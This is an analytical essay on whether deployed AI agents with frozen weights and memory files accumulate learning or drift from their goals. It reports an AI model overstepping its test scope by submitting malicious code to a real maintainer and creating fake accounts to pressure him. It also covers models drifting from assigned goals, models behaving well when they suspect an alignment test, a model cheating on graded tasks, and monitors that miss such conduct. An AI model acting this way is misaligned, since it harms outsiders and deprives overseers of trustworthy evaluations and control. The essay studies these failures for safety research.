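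It is hard to say how many of the manuscripts contain new concepts, because mathematicians find many of the AI papers almost impenetrable, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But a single clear case would refute the claim that language models never invent new concepts.

Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra is narrower, and even a case like that wouldn't refute it. The model already had the concepts of complexity theory in its weights. It had to find a proof and keep track of its own intermediate results, which is less than learning a whole subject in which every term is new. But Byrnes also expects models to fail when their context fills with complicated, interrelated material unlike anything in their training, and a new proof of a major conjecture looks a lot like such material.

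How much this tells us about in-context learning depends on whether the weights were fixed at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), describes a single model that tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. That sounds like ordinary use of a model with frozen weights. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of finding the solutions in tokens, roughly $2,000 worth in all, which is how one would price running a model rather than training it. Neither source states that the weights were fixed, and a system could train on its own attempts while working on a problem. Frozen weights are the more natural reading, but the proof is not conclusive evidence of what a model can do with them.

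Byrnes had also objected that an earlier system relied on a computer proof checker to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such checkers existed. Mowshowitz says the reasoning traces show that OpenAI's model put much of its effort into verification, so it seems to have had some of what Byrnes calls discernment.

If the weights were fixed, the model found the whole proof without any gradient steps. This matters more for the speed claim than whether the model could have learned linear algebra from a book. But the weights would not have stored the proof, so the model would have had to find it again the next time unless someone put it in the prompt.

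## What carries over between sessions, and whether goals drift

A model with frozen weights that loses its context at the end of each session is much like the antelope, whose knowledge dies with it. The model may learn a great deal in a session, but it keeps almost none of what it learned. Writing helped people pass on their knowledge, and developers have found several ways to let a model write to its successors.

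### How text carries learning forward

The simplest way to carry information between sessions is a memory file. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software spends an hour discovering that the tests fail unless a certain server starts first. It writes this in the file before the session ends. At the start of the next session, the software around the model loads the file into the context window, so the model doesn't have to rediscover the problem, even though its weights haven't changed.

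Such notes have to be short because they take up room in the context window. If the window holds a million tokens and half is reserved for work, adding 500 tokens of notes per session fills the other half after 1,000 sessions. Agents can therefore keep longer documents on disk and use the notes to record where to find them.

A single task can also outgrow the context window. The agent then replaces the record of its work so far with a summary and continues from that. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this context compaction and describes it as the dominant approach for long tasks. Compaction usually happens well before the window is full, because models get worse as their context grows. But a badly timed summary can lose information the agent needs. In a web research test described in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary made in the middle of a chain of reasoning left out four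 facts the agent had already verified, and the agent had to guess.

Agents can also pass on what they learn through the work they leave behind. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that shared one code repository over nearly 2,000 sessions. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions and can build the Linux operating system. The code remained after each session ended and its context was lost. Agents working at the same time can also message each other, so one agent's discovery can change what another does within minutes.

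All of this relies on in-context learning and is subject to its limits, which Byrnes and his critics disagree about. Storing the text removes only the limit on how long a lesson can last.

### The Fermat run

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting its proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check line by line. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they proved about 30,300 theorems on the way and wrote 13 million lines of code.

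The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. These attempts still contributed about 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The project succeeded after the team moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University.

On the platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), each theorem has a formal statement, which nobody can change once it is published, and a description in ordinary language. When an agent proves a theorem, it adds the proof and an explanation of the idea behind it. Large theorems link to the smaller ones they depend on. An agent with an empty context can therefore look up which theorems are still unproved and start on one, without having seen any of the earlier planning.

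Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a good example of learning that lasted. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step expected to take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written days earlier already contained the hard part.

Lean checked every proof, but it cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of formalized mathematics in which only about 43 percent of the proved statements had the intended meaning. In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Afterward, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems in the final proof outside the platform, and two independent checking programs accepted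 the result. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

Byrnes complained that Pope's account of culture left out the selection of good ideas. Here Lean did much of that selection by checking proofs, so later agents could build on a stored theorem without rechecking it. Most work has no such checker, so an agent's notes about why customers are leaving, for example, could stay wrong for months.

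Anthropic describes the model as a general-purpose internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. It doesn't mention any updates to the weights during the run, and it credits the platform with turning failure into success. The weights were therefore probably frozen, though Anthropic doesn't say so outright.

The agents kept roughly 3 percent of what they wrote. They produced about 6 billion tokens, and the finished code comes to about 200 million if a line of Lean averages 15 tokens. Pope assumed that culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what people learn, but the two figures are not really comparable, since a token is not a brain update. The 3 percent also includes a lot of repetition, because the agents kept rewriting code that was already in their shared library. According to an assessment that Claude wrote after the run, about a fifth of all lines in the proof files are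 copies of declarations found elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

Anthropic then repeated the project without Prove2Me. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 agents a code repository and an empty database, named one agent the lead, and gave no other guidance on how to organize themselves. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as before, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), adds that the lead spent the first ten minutes setting up five tables in the database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. These tables served as the team's memory. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing the hardest part at under 1 percent,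 but about 750 agents eventually split that part into 2,418 subtasks and proved it.

The second team also started with 47 lemmas that the first had proved. Learning stored as text, unlike learning in the weights, survives when developers train a new model from scratch. An early version of Fable 5.2 could use an older model's results as easily as its own. The lemmas' contribution to the faster time can't be isolated, because the model, the number of agents and the instructions also changed.

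### Forgetting an instruction

So abilities can accumulate in text, at least where something reliable checks it. Whether an agent's goals stay the same as this happens is a separate question, and "goal drift" can mean three different things.

Suppose a company has an agent run its online shop at a profit, and tells it never to email customers at night. The agent might forget the rule about emails because a summary left it out. It might adopt another goal from its context, for instance by reading the records of an earlier agent whose only goal was to increase the number of sales. Or, after months of writing notes on what works, it might develop an aim that nobody gave it and nothing it read suggested, such as piling up cash for its own sake. This last possibility is the closest to the danger in the evolution analogy.

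Forgetting is the easiest to measure. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 constraints in an 88-turn conversation about a software project. Each came up once, in passing, and each differed from what a programmer would normally do. For example, the retry limit was 7 instead of 3, and the client had vetoed a popular database called Redis. The researchers then had the conversation summarized, added more work, summarized the result, and so on. These are the averages of five runs:

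| Rounds of summarization | Total compression | Constraints kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

About 18 of the 20 constraints remained after one round of shortening, about 12 after two and about 9 after three. The first round shortened the text the most but lost the fewest constraints. Each later round only roughly halved the text, but the second lost about a third of the remaining constraints and the third about a quarter.

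The model went back to the usual choices and carried on confidently, with no sign that anything was missing. In a separate test on drug data, the researchers asked directly for facts that a summary had left out, and the model replied every time that it didn't have them. Asking can therefore expose a gap, but only someone who remembers the constraint would know to ask about it.

Zahn and Chana have an interest in summaries doing badly, because they are proposing a rival memory system called Knowledge Objects. Their system stores each fact as a separate database entry, and it kept all 20 constraints. That result was close to guaranteed because nothing summarizes the database, although something still has to recognize each constraint and save it. The exact percentages also depend heavily on the setup. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer 40 percent of questions after a 37-fold compression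 of its facts, but in another it could answer none after a fivefold compression. The finding that constraints disappear with repeated summarizing is more reliable than the 46 percent figure.

*Governance Decay* (2026) also finds that summaries drop rules without any indication. They tend to lose rules specific to one deployment and keep general prohibitions. The paper recommends keeping the specific rules separate from the text that gets summarized, which adds little overhead and works well if somebody can state the rule in a quotable sentence.

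A likely reason for the unevenness is that training has also put the general prohibitions into the weights. If so, an agent that forgets its instructions falls back on the behavior that gradient descent gave it. That can be harmful if, for example, the forgotten rule was to keep customers' data in Europe, but it is almost the opposite of outrunning the outer optimizer.

The first Fermat team was well protected from this kind of drift because its goal was a published statement at the top of the tree, which agents could not edit or shorten when they wrote summaries.

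### Adopting a goal from the context

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, provided the standard experiment on whether an agent keeps to its goal under pressure. An agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, and the messages it receives push toward another, such as cutting emissions. Shareholders complain and news articles praise competitors, but nobody directly tells the agent to change its goal. The researchers then calculate

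drift = share of the budget invested according to the goal without pressure − share invested that way under pressure

If an agent puts 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60 percent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. If the share is higher under pressure, drift counts as zero.

They tested four models, 20 times each. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Agents drifted from both goals, but more from profit toward cutting emissions, perhaps because their training already inclined them that way. Telling an agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test.

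Arike and colleagues also noticed that drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue existing patterns as the context got longer. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with models from late 2025. They first repeated the original experiment, using a drift score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself. Over 30 rounds of pressure to abandon profit, all the newer models showed practically no drift, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

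The researchers then had the newer models continue for 10 more rounds from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, mostly continued the drift. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal without fully pursuing it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to making a profit.

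In a harder version, the instructions were to cut emissions for the first 32 rounds and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini played those rounds and 10 more before a newer model took over. Of the newer models, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The others generally put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent was instructed to use the whole budget. But these models may equally have understood their goal and only partly carried it out.

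A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

These results have limited scope. The first takeover test used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, with 10 runs per model. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest, most models recovered well from a bad transcript. Stronger models have also come out since. But the experiment shows a weakness in shared memory. The database that lets a thousand agents reuse one good lemma could also let them copy one agent's bad habit, even if they resist pressure in a fresh session.

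### Developing a new aim

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the rival goal in an email, an instruction or a transcript. None of the tests could show an agent developing its own goal, because they were not designed to.

Another of Arike and colleagues' experiments comes nearest. They told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then tested whether it switched back. The longer it had spent on profit, the worse it did. They treat this as an early sign of what they call intrinsification, in which an agent comes to want for its own sake something it first pursued as a means. People do this too, for example when they keep working long after they have enough money to retire. But the instructions had named profit from the start, and the agent only had to notice when to stop pursuing it. The old stocks in its portfolio and its long record of buying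 them could explain the result even if its goal hadn't changed.

Very long runs also go wrong in ways that are hard to classify. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns weren't clearly related to how full the context window was, so running out of memory doesn't explain them. They also don't look like cases of an agent pursuing a new aim, since an agent stuck in a loop isn't pursuing any aim effectively.

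Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe how an agent that rewrites its own memory can gradually distort facts, or reinforce a poor way of working each time it records that the method succeeded. Their framework is conceptual, and adopting a poor method is not yet adopting a new aim. If the shop's agent saves cash because it wrongly believes that a large reserve increases profits, a correct set of accounts should change its behavior. Continuing to save after reading them would be better evidence that it values the cash itself.

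A small change to the takeover experiment could test this. Researchers could let an agent keep notes for hundreds of sessions, with no rival goal in its instructions or in anything it reads. They could then give those notes to a fresh copy with the same weights, give another copy no notes, and put both in situations where the assigned goal conflicts with the suspected new one. If only the copy with the notes pursued the new goal, the notes would be the cause. Arike, Menon, Zahn and their colleagues didn't run this test, so their results don't show whether accumulated learning gives agents new goals.

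## Whether the argument covers deployment without updates

The critics' case starts from the fact that gradient descent adjusts the weights after every training batch. A deployed model with frozen weights gets no such adjustments, even if it works for days, fills a memory file and shares its results with a thousand other agents. The premise that training corrects the model at every step is false for this period, so the critics need a different premise to cover it.

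Belrose more or less accepts this. In a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Belrose bases the optimistic case on white-box optimization, whereas a developer who can only edit a frozen model's instructions is relying on prompts. Belrose thinks prompts would still put us in a better position with an AI than we are in with other people, because developers can run many controlled experiments on it. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state.

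These are real advantages, but someone has to use them. Rolling a model back only helps if someone has decided that something is wrong, whereas gradient descent can weaken a harmful habit that nobody has noticed, if the habit raises the loss.

### Are modern humans a deployed system?

Pope denies that the human case has anything to do with deployment. People who use the analogy often describe humans as trained on the savanna and then deployed in the modern world, but he objects that nobody alive today was trained on the savanna. A brain learns throughout life from rewards and failed predictions, so a person born in 1990 and a person born 50,000 years ago are two separate training runs of much the same system in different environments. We should expect them to behave differently, and we can learn little from that difference about how a single trained network will respond to new inputs.

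The argument is a good objection to loose versions of the evolution analogy. Its implications for a deployed model depend on how much the model can learn from its context, which Byrnes and his critics disagree about.

If in-context learning is shallow, a deployed model on its hundredth day of use is still essentially the model that left training, plus some notes. It is unlike a modern person, whose brain formed from infancy in the modern world, so the analogy fails, as Pope says. The model could still do harm, like the maze agent that runs to red objects when the doors are blue, but that would be an ordinary failure of generalization, which we can explain without evolution.

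If in-context learning is deep enough, a model could pick up new concepts, methods and perhaps priorities from weeks of its own notes. Deployment would then closely resemble a fresh training run in Pope's sense, except that no outer optimizer would be correcting the model against an objective its developers chose. Pope's distinction would no longer be reassuring, because he argues that a fresh run in a new environment produces a system that behaves differently.

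Learning might also change a system's abilities a great deal and its aims very little. The Fermat agents accumulated about 30,000 theorems while their goal did not change. Humans have roughly this combination too, although it sounds like the safest one. Our innate drives have probably changed little since our ancestors lived on the savanna, while our knowledge has changed enormously.

### The story of Ev

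Byrnes built a thought experiment around this combination in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. In it, an imaginary designer named Ev makes humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. She wants each of them to be good at passing on their genes, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives to guide it, such as an enjoyment of novelty and beauty that gets them to explore. This design works in her tests.

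In 2025, people still have the drives that evolution gave them, but their behavior is surprising. People who enjoy exploring sit indoors and explore video game worlds. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others use drugs to change evolved traits they dislike, taking Ozempic to reduce hunger, Adderall to improve attention and the pill to prevent pregnancy.

In the story, Ev has done this many times, with organisms including wasps and trees, checking on each after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or a new competitor. Occasionally the animal itself is the cause, as when it digs holes that slowly change the soil it lives in. Humans changed their own surroundings far faster and more wildly than anything else she had made, with basically the same brains throughout. As Byrnes tells a commenter, nobody gave humans larger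 brains or new training data along the way. They went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning and building on what they had learned.

In Byrnes's version, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training of an AI that never really stops learning, which is similar to, but not quite the same as, a frozen model with a growing store of notes. He also doubts how much a model can learn from its context, and at the time he thought that no public model could select good ideas and keep building on them to any significant degree. Since the Fermat run, that no longer holds in mathematics, but Byrnes had already treated mathematics as a special case because nothing like Lean exists for law, military strategy or running a business.

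He also accepts that it would make a real difference if people could supervise an AI while it works, which Ev did not do. So the story shows what can happen when nobody corrects a learner, but leaves open whether anything would correct a deployed model.

### What training leaves in place

A critic could answer that the correction has already happened by the time a company releases a model. Gradient descent has by then scored the model on a huge number of episodes, and in many of them it scored what the model did after reading the prompt, trying things and learning from the results. So training shaped how the model learns from its context as well as what it knew at the start. This is a reconstruction that neither Pope nor Belrose states, but it fits Pope's published claim that the first-order effect of training a model to do something in one circumstance is to make it more likely to do similar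 things in similar circumstances.

However, natural selection also shaped how brains learn. At 20 years per generation, it has had about 15,000 generations to do so since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and in each one it acted on the results of a whole life of learning. The resulting brains learned in ways that served fitness well in lives like those of their ancestors. Correction during training therefore helps when a model is deployed in conditions similar to training, but it guarantees little in other conditions.

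Suppose an agent's notes never cover more than 10 sessions during training, and a bad habit appears only when they cover 300. The habit never appears in training, so training never penalizes it. Training might still prevent the habit if the same weights also affect what the agent does in short episodes, but nobody would know whether it had until the agent had been in use for a while.

Developers can narrow this gap in ways that selection could not. Once they know that agents will work through longer episodes and use notes, they can train models under those conditions. They can also describe what they want in much more detail. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that Ev gave humans only a few crude desires, whereas models have presumably learned from millions of anecdotes, thousands of philosophy books and judges' decisions.

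Byrnes discusses a related hope, that an AI's good motives will persist while it learns by itself. The argument, which he credits to Pope and Beren Millidge, is that people generally find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. Similarly, an AI that had absorbed people's preferences could apply them to things that neither it nor anyone else can do yet.

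Byrnes has two doubts, the first of which is whether an AI's creativity can be kept focused on its task. An AI that can invent new ways to design proteins might also invent new ways to satisfy its own drives, much as people who once climbed hills for the view can now get a similar pleasure from a video game. Soares has argued that this level of ability requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which will lead it to reinterpret what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees. He says the problem won't be fine by default, but he doesn't consider it hopeless.

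He also doubts that obedience would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of a catastrophic leak, so an AI that only does what people want won't stop them. An AI that talked officials out of funding this research would need good judgment, which it couldn't get by copying the preferences that led to the funding.

Developers might also do better than Ev, who never got humans to want fitness itself. With tools for looking inside a network, they might find a concept they approve of and directly make it the AI's goal. Byrnes says only that such plans are not completely certain to end in extinction. With no later adjustment, the goal would have to survive every change in how the AI understands the world, and we have no historical case from which to predict whether it would. He mentions that developers could avoid the question by giving AIs human-like social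 and moral drives and accepting whatever the AIs come to want, as each generation already does with its children.

### The Mythos 5 incident

A real case suggests that good behavior doesn't always carry over to long tasks. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had real internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that come with general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organizations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's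 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" that was part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They went back to just before the model submitted the code and had it summarize its work, as agents do when their context window fills up. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

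With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run (the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it). Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

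The appeal to earlier training is weakest for long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to these tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't confirm this because they didn't have detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The incident is not a good example of a model departing during use from what it learned through gradient descent, though. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave many invalid reasons for doubting it, all of which favored carrying on. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulated world, although it was 2026. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. If so, the model learned the habit through gradient descent, not during use. During deployment, no update could correct it.

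### The weights as a fixed point

Frozen weights have an advantage over a brain, because a developer can get the original model back exactly by clearing its context. Belrose has published part of this reply, in the remark about returning an AI to an earlier state. A stronger version, which is again a reconstruction, is that the weights act as an anchor, so each session starts from the same place however strange the last one became. The agents that forgot their instructions after repeated summarizing seemed to behave like this, since they went back to what a programmer would normally do.

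The objection is that a mistake can survive in the model's notes after its context is cleared. The summary Mythos 5 wrote for itself used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. A copy that continued from this summary would have started with the mistake but without the full record of how the model had reached it.

Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones before their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the inherited wording was not necessary for the attack. The tendency was in the weights, or in how the weights responded to a hacking task that was going badly. This is a problem for the anchor argument because an anchor preserves a model's bad dispositions as firmly as its good ones.

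The model's stated beliefs also changed during a run, although its weights did not. In the 25 runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. It said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing in the evidence supported the change. Resetting the model would undo this, but only if the belief had not yet been written to a summary or a memory file.

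Developers could also delete the notes regularly, but they would lose everything useful the agent learned, so most will want to keep them. They could instead read the notes, which is a form of supervision.

The same experiments give Belrose's claim about prompts some support. The researchers replayed a single moment 225 times for each model, varying what the model remembered, which nobody could do with a human suspect. When they added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, on top of 16 other changes, it continued in only three of 25 runs. Those 16 changes, which supplied evidence, had not had this effect without the instruction. Still, 12 percent is a high failure rate for such a plain instruction, and nobody ran the experiment until after an attack on a stranger.

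### Supervision and retraining

Critics' most common published reply is that people keep correcting AI after gradient descent stops, by watching what deployed models do, stopping the ones that go wrong and training the next version to behave better. Barnett and colleagues credit this cycle with much of the improvement in OpenAI's models, and Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next.

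Byrnes thinks many optimists are relying on some arrangement in which the model suggests ideas and a person decides which are worth keeping, because that is how people use AI now. He doesn't expect this to last, since he thinks people will eventually build AIs that can do the deciding too. He also thinks plans to have AI speed up safety research tenfold are confused. A speedup that large would require AIs that can work out new things by themselves, and those are the AIs the research is supposed to make safe.

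The cycle is also slow. AISI ran its test in July, published an incident report on August 4 and released its analysis of the causes on October 23. A model in training would have gone through many updates in that time.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether newer models behave better. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts because Mythos 5 had gone wrong in that situation. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

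| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent.

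Retraining appears to have produced this improvement within months, but the newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that recognizes a test may behave well because of it, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Hacker Opus cheated on graded tasks and mostly behaved well elsewhere, which showed that a model's behavior can depend heavily on whether it thinks it is being graded.

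The OpenAI models moved in the opposite direction. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Even so, the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a newer version isn't automatically better behaved. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles; in one run, Mythos 5 was unable to set up an email account or get past a captcha. So the two zeros in the table don't mean the same thing, and a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles.

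Supervision also requires people to notice what is happening. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four earlier incidents, an automatic scan checked the company's transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No human team could read that much, so AI makes possible a kind of supervision that Ev could not have had even if she had stayed.

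Yet according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of those incidents, because it would have accepted the justification in the model's reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

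Supervision can deal with problems that nobody foresaw in training, while earlier training and resets can't be relied on to do so. But it is much less thorough than gradient descent, which doesn't require anyone to notice or understand a problem.

### Pope's three conditions in deployment

Pope's list of the conditions for repeating the human leap was about training. Applying it to a deployed agent with frozen weights gives a less clear answer.

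He required a developer to deliberately create an inner optimizer whose objective doesn't include human values. Nobody does this for a deployed agent, but experiments by von Oswald and colleagues showed that training can produce an inner learner without anyone intending it. Whether that learner's objective includes human values is harder to say. The brain has built-in reward circuits that a scientist can study. An agent that learns from its context takes much of its direction from the task, such as making the tests pass or capturing the flag, neither of which includes human values. But its weights contain a great deal about human values from training, and this affects how it does the task. Mythos 5 would say the attack was wrong if asked.

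The inner optimizer also had to have about a billion times more optimization power than the outer one. In a footnote, Pope suggests testing for this by looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does. This test doesn't work in deployment. Taken literally, it finds no such part, because no parameters are changing. If we count the model's steps instead, the ratio is undefined because there are no outer updates.

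Pope's remaining condition was that the inner optimizer run without supervision, limits or interventions from the outer one. Gradient descent doesn't update the model during deployment, so the condition holds, at least as he worded it. But people can limit a deployed agent and intervene in what it does, and nobody played that role alongside natural selection. Whether the agent meets the condition as Pope meant it therefore depends on how closely its users and developers watch it.

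A deployed agent doesn't meet all three conditions, but it comes closer than a model in training. Developers routinely leave an agent to work for a week with frozen weights and a memory file because this is useful, though Pope thought no sane developer would meet the conditions.

### What to count when there are no updates

Steps per update is a sensible measure for comparing brains with models in training, but it doesn't distinguish between uses of a deployed model. A chatbot that answers a question in 200 tokens takes 200 steps with no updates. The first Fermat team took about 6 billion steps, also with no updates, and unlike the chatbot it produced something that lasted. The ratio is undefined in both cases because it requires dividing by zero.

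Comparing the run with all earlier training doesn't help much, because the number of tokens doesn't measure what the agents kept. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the run's 6 billion is only 0.06 percent as many, which makes the run look trivial.

A better measure is how much learning a system keeps between one correction and the next. A correction is anything that can find a change and undo it, such as a gradient step, a person reading the notes, a proof checker rejecting a proof or a developer wiping the memory. This measure is similar to Pope's calculation, which multiplies the steps taken by the share kept, but it also counts corrections that don't come from the outer optimizer.

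Suppose an agent adds 500 tokens of notes per session and works 10 sessions a day:

| Arrangement | Steps per weight update | Notes kept between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, context cleared each session | Undefined | None |
| Memory file, reviewed daily | Undefined | 5,000 tokens |
| Memory file, reviewed every 30 days | Undefined | 150,000 tokens |
| Memory file, never reviewed | Undefined | Grows until the file is full |

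This also gives sensible results for the other cases. The amount is tiny for an antelope or a model in training, and enormous for humans with writing.

The measure is still crude. It counts the amount of text, but a single sentence saying that the customers are not real people could matter more than 150,000 tokens about servers. It treats all corrections as equally good, although reviewers can fix only the problems they recognize. It also applies only to the claim about speed. Mythos 5 did not need months of accumulated notes to attack somebody, since whatever was wrong with it was probably there when training ended.

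*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, which treats Ev's absence as a form of slack, proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their alignment transfers to a new situation. Researchers could run a similar comparison without any training. They could give two copies of a model the same long job, review one copy's notes every day and the other's once a month, and then put both in a new situation. If the copy with monthly reviews strayed further from its instructions, the time between corrections would matter even with frozen weights. If the two behaved alike, that would be some evidence that frozen weights do more to keep a model's behavior stable than the objections suggest.

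## What changes when weights are updated during deployment

Developers could also let the weights keep changing after release. If the weights changed slightly with every page a model read, correction would again be frequent and would again reach the weights, as the critics' argument requires. But the argument also requires those changes to optimize an objective that covers the model's behavior, and most working methods for changing weights during use optimize some other objective.

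### Training on the text as it arrives

Test-time training means continuing to train a model on the text it is processing. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, do this in batches of about 1,000 tokens:

1. The model reads a batch, predicting each token from the ones before it.
2. The software averages the loss over the batch and calculates the slopes, as in ordinary training.
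3. The weights move one step downhill, and the model reads the next batch with the new weights.

For example, suppose a text consists of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a model with one weight, w, predicts each number by multiplying the previous one by w. The weight starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.05 and the loss is half the squared error. If the model takes a gradient step after every prediction, w rises to 1.05, then 1.24, then 1.85. It then predicts 14.8 for the next number, which should be 16. With w frozen at 1, it would have predicted 8.

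In the real system, attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so older text affects the output mainly through the weights. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network change. The attention layers stay frozen, because updating them made training unstable. Each updated part of the network also has a second layer, which stays frozen to protect what the model learned in its original training.

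Updating an ordinary model in this way helps only slightly, because its original training didn't prepare it for the updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights as well. They updated the model on each training text, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce that loss. The method therefore has an inner and an outer loop, an arrangement Pope considered inefficient.

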